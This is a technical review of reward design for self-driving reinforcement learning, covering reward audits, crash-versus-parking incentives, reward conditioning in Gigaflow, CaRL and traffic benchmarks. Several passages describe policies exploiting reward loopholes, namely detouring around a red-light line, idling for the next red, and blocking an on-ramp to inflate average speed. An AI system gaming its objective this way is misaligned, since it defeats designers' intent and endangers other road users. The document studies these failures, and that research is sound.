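The reward published with CARLA in 2017 is one of the seven. It gave 1 point for every metre of progress, and Knox and colleagues calculated that a severe crash would lower the reward by about 2 points, nearly all of them for leaving the lane. On a 1 km route, crashing halfway gave a total of 501, compared with 0 for staying parked. Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019) subtracted 10 points for a collision, which a car on their roundabout could regain in about a fifth of a second at 5 m/s.

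Both reward functions still give a policy an incentive to avoid crashing, because a completed drive receives about twice as much reward as one that ends halfway. But neither gives it an incentive to stay put when the risk is high.

### The indifference test

The other two rewards ranked the parked car above the crash, so the third check asks how much risk they would tolerate. Knox and colleagues looked for the probability of success $p$ at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

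$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Suppose that staying parked returns 0, a successful drive 10 and a crash −90. Then $p$ is 0.9, so driving is worthwhile only if more than nine drives in ten succeed. At that point the car completes nine drives for every crash, and the crash itself comes halfway through another. On a route of length $L$, the distance per collision is

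$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right)L$$

which is 9.5 km if the route is 1 km long.

The two rewards make driving worthwhile at 1.02 km and 0.11 km per collision. Knox and colleagues roughly estimated how often drunk 16- and 17-year-olds crash in the United States. None of the nine rewards set a stricter safety threshold than that crash rate, and even the stricter of these two would make driving worthwhile for a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the teenagers.

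The distances exaggerate the problem somewhat, because these two tasks were very short and real journeys include long stretches that are easier. The stricter reward came from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds on maps 40 metres across, and the other came from a junction crossing of about 20 metres. Even counted per attempt, the break-even crash rates are far too high, at one in 26 drives for LeTS-Drive and one in six for the junction crossing.

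Under the junction reward of Isele and colleagues (2018), the collision risk worth taking depends heavily on the alternative to going. The reward is +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.05 for each second. If the alternative is to sit at the junction until the 20-second limit, going is worthwhile at any collision risk below 16.5%. If a safe gap will come in ten seconds, the gap rule from the theory of waiting puts the limit at 4.5%, ignoring discounting. The indifference test therefore overstates the risk worth taking when the car only has to wait a little longer.

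Low collision penalties have a practical purpose. A beginner crashes constantly, and if the penalty is harsh, it can learn to stay parked, which earns more than driving at its current skill but keeps it from improving. With the returns in the worked example, a learner that crashes on half its drives averages −40 for driving and 0 for parking. If a crash returned −5 instead, driving would average 2.5.

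Knox and colleagues replied that the penalty can start small and grow to its true value as the policy improves. If success returns 10, a learner that crashes on half its drives gains by driving only if a crash returns more than −10. The limit is −90 for a learner that crashes on one drive in ten, and −990 for one that crashes on one in 100. Training could also start from a policy that already drives reasonably well.

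The reply shows that a lenient penalty doesn't have to be permanent. However, Knox and colleagues did not show that learning succeeds under a reward that passes their checks, leaving that to later work. If the penalty grows faster than the policy improves, the car could still learn to stay parked.

### Tuning by trial and error

Eight of the author teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a sum of terms, trained a policy on it, and changed the weights or the terms until the policy drove satisfactorily. This process can fit the reward to one learning algorithm, or to the short training runs that designers use while tuning.

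Trial-and-error reward design can overfit the reward to the simulated traffic. If the other cars always brake, a small collision penalty may look sufficient, and the designer has no reason to raise it. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) examines this practice.

Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, step length and ending conditions. The discount factor and step length together determine how much weight an agent gives to later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 and steps of a tenth of a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for 37% of its value. With the same discount factor and the two-second steps that Huegle and colleagues (2019) used on a motorway, it counts for 95%.

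The audit shows which drives a reward favours, but not how the trained policies behaved. Only three of the eight papers with shaping reported the return, so it is often unclear whether a policy crashed because of its reward or because it had not learned to maximise it. The 19 papers date from 2017 to 2020 and describe research systems, so the results can't be carried over to commercial robotaxis.

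### Rewards since the audit

Nobody appears to have repeated this count on newer rewards. Abouelazm and colleagues criticised many of the same weaknesses in 2024 but did not score individual formulas. The only framework they found for validating rewards was the eight checks, some of which they considered impractical to apply by hand.

Software can automate part of an audit. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) represents a reward as a set of states with rules for moving between them. A program then searches for sequences of events that break a requirement, for example by letting the car keep gaining reward after an unsafe situation. Designers can fix the fault before training starts. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) instead searches for traffic scenes that expose a bad reward. Some of the most useful scenes did not look difficult. In one, the faulty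 reward led the car to crash on a nearly empty road with two human-driven vehicles.

The indifference test can be applied to the reward that Sisask and colleagues used for their Tartu policies in 2026, although they did not apply it themselves. Their reward gives 0.25 for each of up to eight waypoints and, at the strictest setting, subtracts 2 for a collision at 10 m/s. Ignoring the small rewards at each step, a full drive returns 2, a crash halfway returns 1 − 2 = −1, and staying parked returns 0. Driving and staying parked therefore have the same expected return at a success probability of $p$ = 1/3, or two crashes for every success. The waypoints are about five seconds apart, so the route is about 400 metres long at 10 m/s. One full drive and two halfway crashes cover about 800 metres, so the reward breaks even at about one collision every 0.4 km.

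That result is too harsh, because the test assumes that a car that holds back earns no further reward. In training, such a car can still drive on and collect its waypoints, whereas a crash at this setting ends the drive. With four waypoints left, a crash therefore lowers the total reward by 3, or by more if the drive would have continued beyond them. Waiting ten seconds for a safe gap loses only 0.025, the reward the car would have received for moving. By the gap rule, going is worthwhile only if the risk of a crash is below 0.8%. Discounting would raise that limit, perhaps considerably.

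Sisask and colleagues also made some of their simulated drivers reckless to vary behaviour in the training traffic. They drew each car's collision penalty at random. When the penalty is in the lower half of the range, crashing halfway at 10 m/s earns a higher return than staying parked, so these drivers fail the second check by design.

Other recent reward functions also penalise collisions lightly. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* gives 1 for reaching the goal, subtracts 0.75 for a collision and lets the drive continue afterwards. A car that hits another and still arrives scores 0.25, more than it would by staying parked. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for arriving and subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Counting only these terms, the average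 return from driving is positive if more than three in eight drives succeed, even if every failed drive hits a pedestrian or cyclist.

Two reward designs from 2026 reduce the incentive to take risks for the sake of progress. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) multiplies the progress reward by factors for speed, comfort, time to collision and other aspects of driving quality. If the factor for time to collision falls to 0.1, the car loses 90% of its progress reward at that step, and driving faster can't fully make up for the loss. A collision sets the return for the whole 3.2-second stretch to −5, whatever reward the car had accumulated. *CRAFT* (2026) penalizes the car for moving too slowly where it should proceed, but only after checking that the path ahead is clear. Unlike a fixed penalty at every step, this one should not push a waiting car into a tight gap.

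### Alternatives to hand-written rewards

Designers can avoid weights by ranking the goals, so that no amount of progress can compensate for a collision. But any movement in traffic carries some risk, so a strict ranking could keep the car waiting indefinitely. The ranked method that Abouelazm and colleagues describe therefore sets a threshold for each goal, and engineers have to tune these thresholds by hand, as they do weights.

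A program can also learn the reward from people who watch pairs of drives and choose the better one. It fits a reward that gives the chosen drives higher returns. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from a hand-written reward but treats it only as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. In unfamiliar situations, the method plans cautiously.

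A learned reward is hard to check because there is no correct formula to compare it with. Knox and colleagues suggested applying their checks to learned rewards too. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a reward's ranking of behaviour agrees with a person's, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends that work from tuning rewards to learning them. The 2025 paper warns that the measure is unreliable if people's stated preferences do not reflect what they really think. That could easily happen when people judge gaps in traffic, since a turn that looks timid on a screen may feel close enough from the passenger seat.

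Language models can also write rewards, but they may repeat familiar mistakes. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) examined 200 rewards that a language model wrote for a racing game. Common terms included avoiding collisions, making progress, overtaking cleanly and staying near the centre of the track. The last term is the kind of shaping that had spoiled the racing lines of Jaritz and colleagues' car.

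Knox and colleagues proposed expressing every outcome in money, so that all the terms would share a unit. Some of the prices already exist. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, a figure chosen here for illustration, ten seconds are worth about 6 cents. Saving ten seconds on a turn would then justify a risk of one death in about 200 million turns.

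Knox and colleagues knew of no driving policy trained to maximise such a reward. Rare, heavily penalised accidents would add noise to training, which would be a serious obstacle, and someone would still have to decide how large the penalty for frightening another driver should be.

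## Simulation experiments that change the reward

To find out how a reward actually makes a policy drive, researchers train policies in simulation under different rewards and compare the results.

An early example is *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos, 2019), which trained a car to drive on a simulated three-lane motorway using a reward made up entirely of penalties. The car lost 20 points for a collision and $0.5(v-v_d)^2$ points every second for driving at speed $v$ instead of its desired speed $v_d$. It also lost points for getting close to the car ahead or behind, and very small amounts for accelerating and changing lanes. According to Makantasis and colleagues, the weight on the speed penalty, here 0.5, sets how aggressive or conservative the policy becomes. If the weight is too small, the car drives very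 slowly or does not move at all.

A stationary car avoids most of the other penalties in the formula, so the speed penalty is its main reason to move. If speeds are in metres per second, a car following a lorry at 4 m/s below the desired speed loses 8 points a second, and in two and a half seconds it loses as much as it would in a collision. With a weight of 0.01 on the speed penalty, that would take about two minutes.

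The remark comes from an account of setting reward weights by trial and error. It is now mostly of historical interest because later experiments vary the weights systematically and count the outcomes.

### Reward conditioning in Gigaflow

Reward conditioning trains one policy on many sets of reward weights and gives it the weights as an input, because training a separate policy for every set would be slow. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used it in Gigaflow, the self-play system they built at Apple and describe in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. The table lists the reward terms that matter most for driving style, and its last column gives the weights they used for a long test of cautious driving.

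| Term | Reward or penalty | Weight in training | Cautious setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | +1 for each waypoint or destination reached | Fixed | Same |
| Collision | Minus the weight, and minus 0.1 for each m/s of speed | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Leaving the road | Minus the weight | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Red light | Minus the weight for crossing the line | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Comfort | Minus the weight for each limit on acceleration or jerk exceeded in a step | 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 |
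| Forward motion | +0.0025 per second above 2.5 m/s | Fixed | Same |
| Time | −0.000025 per second, except when stationary | Fixed | Same |

Other terms reward the car for keeping to its lane and penalise it for reversing.

At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a random set of reward weights for each agent. One car might get a collision weight of 2.7 and another 0.2. Both cars run the same network, which receives each car's weights along with its view of the road. The simulator calculates each car's reward using that car's weights, so a good choice for the second car may be a poor choice for the first. Because the network has the weights as inputs, it learns over enough episodes how the best action changes with them.

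At 10 m/s, the first car loses 3.7 points for a collision and the second loses 1.2. If crossing a junction is worth 1 point and nothing else differs, the gap rule implies that the second car should accept about twice as much risk as the first.

The mixture of drivers also makes the task harder. A car observes the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles but not their reward weights or destinations, so it can't tell whether an oncoming car's reward penalizes collisions. If every car had the same weights, the policy could learn to rely on one predictable response. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also made some drivers erratic. Up to 5% of agents occasionally fail to detect other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. These agents' inputs don't indicate that they will behave this way, and the learner does not train on their drives.

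Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also had to deal with the impatience that discounting causes. Their discount factor is 0.999 per step of 0.3 seconds, so a ten-second wait lowers the value of later rewards by about 3%. A car with 3 points still to earn would lose 0.1 by waiting, so waiting is the better choice only if its red-light weight is above 0.1. At a sixty-second light the loss would be 0.54, and about half of the cars would do better to run the light. The researchers therefore limited red lights in the simulator to ten seconds, which made the policy more patient without changing the reward. The policy still coped with much longer red lights in later tests. They attribute this to its reactive design, since the network has no memory of how long the car has been waiting.

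They also switched off the small time penalty for stationary cars, to make them more likely to wait. But a waiting car still misses the reward for forward motion, which is a hundred times larger per second than the penalty.

### What Gigaflow achieved

Gigaflow ran 38,400 simulated worlds at once, each with up to 150 agents. In under ten days on eight graphics processors, the agents drove 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving. At the quoted cost of under $5 per million km, the run would have cost less than about $8,000.

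Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy on three benchmarks without further training. On a set of long CARLA routes it scored 92, compared with 83 for the best earlier driver they ran themselves. This is a weaker test of unfamiliar roads than the other two benchmarks, because the Gigaflow policy had trained on altered versions of CARLA maps. On nuPlan it scored 93.8, compared with 92.2 for the best earlier system. In Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings, it collided in 0.43% of scenes, compared with 4.59% for a policy trained by behaviour cloning. They reviewed its 187 collisions in Waymax and judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault.

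These scores are a poor measure of how assertive the policy is. CARLA penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan does not penalise it and gives a large reward for forward progress.

Engineers fix a driving style at deployment by entering one set of weights and leaving it unchanged. Gigaflow's record of 3 million km between incidents came from tests in which every car had the cautious weights in the table. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also removed the random disturbances to the cars' movements, used ordinary traffic lights and padded the perceived vehicle size by 10 cm on each side. The record therefore applies to cautious cars driving among other cautious cars, in easier conditions than in training.

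Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also examined which inputs most affect the driving. They drew 200 random sets of weights, ran each through the same nuPlan scenes and grouped the resulting paths. The preferred position in the lane explained the most variation, followed by how close to its goal the car had to pass. The next four were the weights on staying centred, comfort, staying parallel to the lane and keeping up speed in the lane. With a low comfort weight, the car took turns more aggressively.

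The collision weight was not among these six, possibly because the scenes are short and few force a choice between going and waiting. Still, a developer who wants a more assertive car can't assume that the collision weight is the most effective one to change.

The policy also drove at different speeds from human drivers. In a Waymo challenge that measures how closely simulated traffic matches recorded traffic, Gigaflow scored 0.62 overall, compared with 0.72 for the recordings. On speed alone it scored 0.26, while several systems trained on human driving scored above 0.42. It did much better on avoiding collisions, for which its reward has an explicit term.

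### Changing the weights of a trained policy

In the Tartu study, Sisask and colleagues tested how much the weights change behaviour. They adapted Gigaflow's method and recorded what happened to simulated cars with different weights during the last tenth of training. Because the simulator assigned the weights at random, the comparison works like a randomised trial.

In 49% of collisions between vehicles, one of the two had a collision weight below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 19% of random pairs. Both cars had weights that low in 8% of collisions, compared with 1% of all pairs.

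When one driver had a low weight, the other driver's weight made little difference. Sisask and colleagues suggest that avoiding a collision takes cooperation, and that one driver's ability to prevent it alone is limited. This limits what a developer can achieve by raising the collision penalty of a single car in mixed traffic.

Raising the weight for hitting the road edge made cars leave the road less often, but only up to 0.25. This is probably because a car gains little by hitting the edge, so a modest penalty is enough to remove the incentive. Pushing in front of another car can save time, which may be why the collision weight matters over a wider range.

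The collision result is harder to interpret because a collision ends the drive only for cars with a weight of at least 0.5. Cars with lower weights lose fewer points and can also keep earning rewards or crash again. The penalty for leaving the road has the same cut-off, but the rate of leaving the road had already levelled off at a weight of 0.25, so ending the drive seems to have had little additional effect.

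High reward weights did not make the policy reliably careful. For their benchmark tests, Sisask and colleagues set every reward weight to the highest value used in training. They reviewed 56 failures in Waymax, where the other cars follow IDM. In 11% of the failures, the car moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it, and in 13% the car left too little room when passing. They concluded that their policies rely too heavily on other drivers to cooperate.

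In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared driving styles more directly. They changed one trained policy's style through the reward weights, leaving the network unchanged, and tested it on BehaviorBench, a benchmark from *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) whose traffic includes aggressive, normal and cautious policies. A drive scores zero if the car fails to reach its goal, leaves the road or causes a collision. Wei and colleagues then retrained the policy and tested it again.

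| Style setting | Score before | At-fault collisions before | Score after | At-fault collisions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 58.5 | 3.75% | 66.6 | 2.57% |
| Halfway | 64.2 | 4.03% | 73.6 | 1.79% |
| Aggressive | 69.9 | 4.38% | 73.6 | 1.92% |

Before the retraining, a more aggressive setting raised both the score and the rate of at-fault collisions. The score rose because most failures were timeouts. At the normal setting, the car ran out of time in 23.1% of drives and caused a collision in 3.8%. Part of the gain from aggressive driving comes from the deadline, because each drive lasts nine seconds and a car that waits ten seconds for a safe gap fails however well it drives.

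The retraining method finds moments when a different driving style would have helped. When a drive fails, the program retries it from an earlier point in five styles, from cautious to aggressive. It keeps a retry only if the car reaches its goal and no other vehicle crashes or leaves the road because of the change. If the retry succeeds again with fresh random draws, the program trains the policy to reproduce it at the normal setting. The retrained policy completed 45.9% of the drives that had timed out on the benchmark's harder scenes. After the same amount of ordinary training, the policy completed only 4.9% of them, although its at-fault collision rate at the normal setting was slightly lower, at 2.17%.

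Wei and colleagues also trained a policy to copy the aggressive style all the time. It scored 65.4 at the normal setting, which was nearly as good, but caused collisions in 4.46% of drives. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from being assertive at the right moments. After the retraining, the aggressive setting even had fewer at-fault collisions than the normal one, but this difference is tentative because there were only three training runs.

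The check on other vehicles is weak because it counts only crashes and departures from the road. A retry that forces another driver to brake hard would pass. On a real street, passengers and other drivers might object to a car that had learned from such retries.

### Rewarding progress alone

Gigaflow's reward has many terms, and several of them are the kind of shaping that Knox and colleagues criticised. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, argue for rewarding progress along the route and almost nothing else:

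$$r_t = \Delta_t \prod_i p_{i,t} - T_t$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes in one step. Each factor $p_{i,t}$ is 1 if the car respects a soft limit, such as the speed limit, and less than 1 otherwise. A collision or another serious violation ends the drive, and $T_t$ also subtracts 1 point for a collision or a red light. The car can earn at most 100 points on a route.

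Jaeger and colleagues compared this design with the reward from Roach, an earlier CARLA driver. The Roach reward is a sum of terms. One of them rewards the car for matching a desired speed, which hand-written rules calculate at each step. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car receives the full reward for speed for as long as it waits. In CARLA, lights are often red for a long time and green only briefly.

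Some policies learned to stay put when the light turned green and wait for the next red. Many eventually stopped doing this, but the final policy still slowed down as it approached green lights, apparently to catch the next red. This would probably look like caution to an observer, but it came from a loophole in the reward and had nothing to do with risk.

Batch size, the number of simulated steps used for each update of the network, also had different effects under the two rewards. The table shows CARLA driving scores out of 100, averaged over five training runs.

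| Reward | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

At the usual batch size, the simple reward was worse. It gives the learner less guidance at each moment, which helps explain why earlier designers added so many terms. With larger batches, the Roach policy did not drive at all on many routes, because it could collect rewards for position and orientation without moving. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger batches smooth out the random variation that might otherwise have led the policy out of this behaviour.

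Jaeger and colleagues used large batches to run many simulators in parallel, which let them train on 300 million steps. The resulting policy scored 64, compared with 73 for PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver that receives advance information about the test scenarios. The learned car drove 31% faster than PDM-Lite and hit other vehicles twice as often. Some of those collisions were not its fault, because CARLA counts a collision against the car under test even when another car hits it from behind.

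On nuPlan, a version of CaRL trained for 500 million steps scored 90.6 among traffic that reacts to it. Gigaflow scored 93.8 on the same scenes after a trillion training steps, about 2,000 times as many. The comparison favours CaRL somewhat, because CaRL trained in nuPlan and Gigaflow did not.

The CaRL reward still fails one of Knox and colleagues' checks because it gives 49 points to a car that crashes halfway and none to a parked car. Jaeger and colleagues included no term for arriving sooner, since discounting already makes early progress worth more. The incentive to arrive sooner therefore depends almost entirely on the discount factor.

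If half the route remains and discounting is as strong as in Gigaflow, the car loses about 1.6 points by waiting ten seconds for a safe gap and 51 by colliding, ignoring the soft limits. It should therefore go if the risk of a collision is below about 3%. Raising the collision penalty from 1 to 10 would lower that threshold only to 2.7%, because most of what the car loses in a crash is the reward from the rest of its route. To make the car wait for larger gaps, a developer would do better to weaken the discounting or make the collision penalty far larger.

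### Missing terms

Changing a weight can't help if the reward has no term for the behaviour. In the Tartu study, the policy received no reward for stopping at a stop line and no penalty for driving over one. Sisask and colleagues left both terms out deliberately. Their map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and yield signs are much more common in Tartu, so they wanted the car to stop only when it had to give way.

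CARLA requires cars to stop at stop signs, but the policy often didn't. In most of the 117 violations that Sisask and colleagues watched, the car either had no one to yield to or yielded in the wrong place, and only 14% of the violations were dangerous. The policy had therefore learned from the collision penalty to slow for traffic in most cases, but nothing in its training had taught it to stop for the sign.

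The collision penalty did not teach the agent the right of way either. In the encounters at Tartu junctions, the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time. Hiding the stop lines changed only one encounter and, unexpectedly, the car behind the stop line went first when the line was visible and yielded when it was hidden.

The policy also treated pedestrians inconsistently. It stopped for a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk in 39% of 64 scenes, but yielded to one already walking across in 85%, mostly by driving behind the person. This is roughly what one would expect from a policy that has learned to avoid collisions, because a person standing on the kerb is not in its way and it gains nothing by stopping.

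Driving agents can also learn useful habits that have no reward term of their own, such as changing lanes before a turn. In 128 scenes, the car started in the wrong lane for its turn, and it moved to the correct lane in all but one. When turning right, it usually moved over almost at once, but when turning left it changed lanes only one to three seconds before the turn. The reward has no term for changing lanes early or gradually, and a late change might alarm a human driver behind.

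The missing terms can be hard to add. Sisask and colleagues propose a penalty for driving past a pedestrian who is waiting to cross, but they have not found a general way for a program to decide whether a car has yielded at a stop line. A car that slows slightly might be giving way or taking a bend, and the vehicle with priority might have been too far away to matter. Human driving data could teach such behaviour without a formula for it.

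### Terms measured in the wrong place

A reward can contain the right term with a high enough weight and still fail because the simulator measures the behaviour badly. In the Tartu simulator, a traffic light is a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction. The car loses points if it touches the line while it is red. The line does not extend across the oncoming lane.

Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA. In 16% of them, the policy avoided the penalty by steering into the oncoming lane and driving round the end of the stop line into the junction. Raising the red-light weight would not have stopped this, because a car that misses the line incurs no penalty at any weight. A larger penalty for touching the line also makes the detour more attractive. Sisask and colleagues suggest penalising the car for driving through the junction while the light is red.

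In the other 84% of violations, the car had crossed the line before the light turned red but had not yet fully entered the junction. The training simulator allowed this, but CARLA counted it as a violation. Because the definitions differed, these cases are weak evidence that the car would run a red light.

Gigaflow very rarely ran red lights in the same benchmark, although Sisask and colleagues believe that it represents red lights in much the same way. They do not know why, but Gigaflow's network was about ten times larger and trained on far more driving, so it may have learned to avoid the detour because it was too risky. Finding a loophole in a reward does not prove that a policy will use it.

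An older experiment, well known in research on reward loopholes, suggests that more capable learners can do worse. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) simulated cars joining a motorway from an on-ramp. The designer's true goal was a short average commute, but the learner's reward, called the proxy, was the average speed of all the cars. Faster traffic usually means shorter journeys, so the two seem equivalent.

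The learned car merged when its policy network was small, but with a larger network it stopped on the ramp and stayed there. Blocking the ramp raised the average speed because each merging car slows the motorway traffic a little, and most of the cars are on the motorway. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 20 cars all travel at 20 m/s after merging, their average speed is 20 m/s. If two cars stay stopped on the ramp and the other 18 travel at 25 m/s, the average is 22.5 m/s, so the proxy (average speed) improves even though two cars never merge.

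*Correlated Proxies* (2024) later reused the task and reported the same outcome. The learned car stops indefinitely, the cars behind it cannot pass, and the average commute time grows for as long as the simulation runs. Pan and colleagues use the term "phase transition" for this kind of sudden change in behaviour when a model becomes more capable. A reward can therefore pass its tests with a small network and fail with a larger one.

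The experiment also shows that a car's apparent style can be misleading. The car refused to merge because it had learned that blocking the road earned more reward, though its refusal looked like extreme caution. A larger penalty for collisions would have given it another incentive to stay where it was.

Pan and colleagues distinguish a wrong weight from two measurement problems, which are using the wrong quantity, such as speed in place of commute time, and measuring the right quantity over too small an area, as with the Tartu stop line. Wrong weights, wrong measurements and missing terms are three broad causes of bad behaviour, and each needs a different repair.

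| Cause | Example | Result | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | Speed penalty too small (Makantasis and colleagues) | The car crawls or stops | Change the weight |
| Missing term | No reward for yielding at a stop line (Sisask and colleagues) | The main-road car yields in 59% of encounters | Add a term or use human driving data |
| Term measured in the wrong place | Red line covers only one lane (Sisask and colleagues) | The car goes round it | Measure the violation across the whole junction |

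Reward conditioning lets an engineer quickly distinguish a wrong weight from other faults by raising the relevant weight on a trained policy and checking whether the behaviour changes. If the car still drives round the red line at the highest setting, the fault is in how the simulator measures the violation. The method works only within the range of weights used in training.

### What the simulated results leave open

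The effect of a reward depends on where the policy trains. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained policies by self-play on different numbers of maps. With no human data and 10 maps, the policy caused a collision in 42.8% of drives among IDM traffic. With 50,000 maps, the rate was 3.8%. The policy mainly needed more varied roads, but a developer who saw only the first result might blame the collision penalty.

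With 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of human demonstrations also cut the rate of at-fault collisions among IDM traffic from 28.9% to 16.8%. Adding three hours cut it only to 21.8%. *SPACeR* takes a related approach, using a model of human driving to provide part of the reward. Both methods address conventions that are hard to write into a formula, such as who goes first at a stop line.

It is also uncertain how much of this behaviour would carry over to real roads. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues make no claim about physical driving, and Jaeger and colleagues leave the transfer to real cars for future work. Comfort is a particular problem because CARLA has no reference values for what people find comfortable. Jaeger and colleagues set wide comfort limits and warn that the resulting driving might be unpleasant in a real car.

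*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that driving learned by self-play carries over to real-world sensor observations after a light adaptation of the perception system. This result covers what the car sees, but not how people would respond to a car that pushes into a gap, because people in recorded data can't react to the car.

Even in simulation, researchers have largely not measured how the collision weight affects the gap a car requires. The studies of Gigaflow, CaRL, the Tartu policies and CounterPlay report collisions, scores, completed routes and sometimes who yielded, but not how many seconds of gap a car requires at each collision weight, which would show most directly how assertive it is. Reward conditioning would make this easy to measure. An experimenter could bring the same car to the same junction thousands of times, vary the gap and the collision weight,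 and record when it goes.

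## Simulation experiments that change the surrounding traffic

The reward sets the penalty for a collision, but whether pushing into a gap causes one depends largely on the other drivers. Researchers can therefore keep the reward fixed and change the traffic, either while training a policy or while testing it.

### Road rules from crowding and poor sensors

Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, asked whether cars would develop traffic rules that nobody had rewarded. They trained a shared policy to drive every car in a small simulated scene, with this reward at each step:

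$$r_t = [\text{arrived}] - [\text{crashed}] - \frac{1}{T}\,\frac{d_t}{d_0} - \frac{1}{T}\,\frac{\lVert a_t - a_{t-1}\rVert}{a_{\max}}$$

The first two terms give 1 point for reaching the destination and subtract 1 for hitting something or leaving the road, which also ends the drive. The third encourages the car to hurry by penalising the remaining distance $d_t$ as a share of the initial distance $d_0$. The last is a small penalty for abrupt changes in the action $a$. $T$ is the number of steps in a drive, so a car that stood still throughout would lose 1 point, the same as if it crashed immediately. No part of the reward depends on lanes, signals or right of way.

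Pal and colleagues then varied the number of cars and the quality of their sensors. Each car measured the distance to the nearest object along a ring of rays reaching 50 metres, and the simulator blanked a random share of these rays at every step.

A car alone at a junction had no need to follow the traffic light. The cars ran the light less often when there were more of them and when their sensors were worse. The researchers argue that a car with a clear view can cross safely on red, whereas one that might miss an approaching car needs the light. The light was a number (0, 0.5 or 1) with no built-in meaning, so the researchers had to watch the trained cars to find out which value they treated as red.

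Lanes appeared in a similar way once the cars could choose their own paths. In sparse traffic, the cars circulated as if at a roundabout. With eight cars and perfect sensors, they formed two lanes on the right-hand side of the road. Blanking 25% or 50% of the sensor rays made them keep to lanes more consistently, but at 75% the policy learned poorly and the pattern weakened.

Some of the other conventions only partly matched human ones. At a junction taken from a real map, the car that arrived first left first about 85% of the time. On a one-way highway the faster cars gathered on the right, whereas in countries that drive on the right they normally use the left lanes. The cars kept a safe following distance 98.5% of the time, compared with 99.6% in recorded human driving, but the test was lenient because it was based only on how fast one car was closing on another. Two cars travelling a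 metre apart at the same speed would count as safe.

The scenes were small, and the results may depend on details of the set-up. Still, the results raise a concern about larger training runs that give the policy exact positions, because perfect information removes one reason to rely on signals and markings. The Tartu policies also had exact positions and made almost no use of stop lines. This fits Pal and colleagues' account, although the two studies differ in many other ways.

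### One policy among eight kinds of traffic

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (May 2026) keeps each trained planner fixed and changes the cars around it. Its benchmark, BehaviorBench, starts from nine-second recordings in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which covers six US cities. One set of 1,000 scenes is a random sample, and the other contains the 1,000 scenes that scored highest for interaction, based on factors such as crossing paths, short times to collision and the number of nearby vehicles.

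The benchmark compares five planners:

- An IDM planner follows its lane and the car ahead.
- PDM-Closed, the rule-based winner of a 2023 planning competition, assumes that other vehicles will hold their present velocity. It tries 15 versions of lane following at different speeds and picks the best, but it cannot change lanes.
- SMART is an imitation model that learned from Waymo recordings.
- The self-play policy trained among copies of itself, with rewards only for reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road.
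- A hybrid combines PDM-Closed with the self-play policy.

IDM, SMART and self-play cars also serve as surrounding traffic, and replayed recordings are a fourth kind. A single reward-conditioned policy provides three more, with its style set to aggressive, normal or cautious, and the eighth kind mixes these styles in one scene. A failed drive scores zero. Any other drive can earn up to 100 points, with 50 for staying aligned with the lane and 50 for keeping to its centre and for comfort. The table gives mean scores on the interactive scenes.

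| Surrounding traffic | IDM planner | PDM-Closed | SMART | Self-play | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 20.5 | 29.1 | 33.3 | 59.5 | 59.4 |
| IDM | 15.1 | 24.0 | 27.7 | 46.7 | 48.5 |
| SMART | 15.7 | 30.4 | 36.2 | 48.5 | 54.1 |
| Replayed recordings | 12.1 | 20.6 | 37.7 | 38.8 | 41.7 |
| Aggressive | 19.6 | 34.0 | 34.9 | 58.4 | 64.0 |
| Normal | 19.2 | 29.6 | 33.2 | 54.1 | 61.1 |
| Cautious | 12.4 | 16.5 | 21.5 | 44.3 | 47.6 |
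| Mixed styles | 16.4 | 24.6 | 29.5 | 51.5 | 56.7 |

The self-play policy scored 59.5 among other self-play cars, 46.7 among IDM cars and 38.8 among replayed human trajectories. The benchmark paper concludes that the policy overfitted to the drivers it trained with, learning how they behave but not how to handle others.

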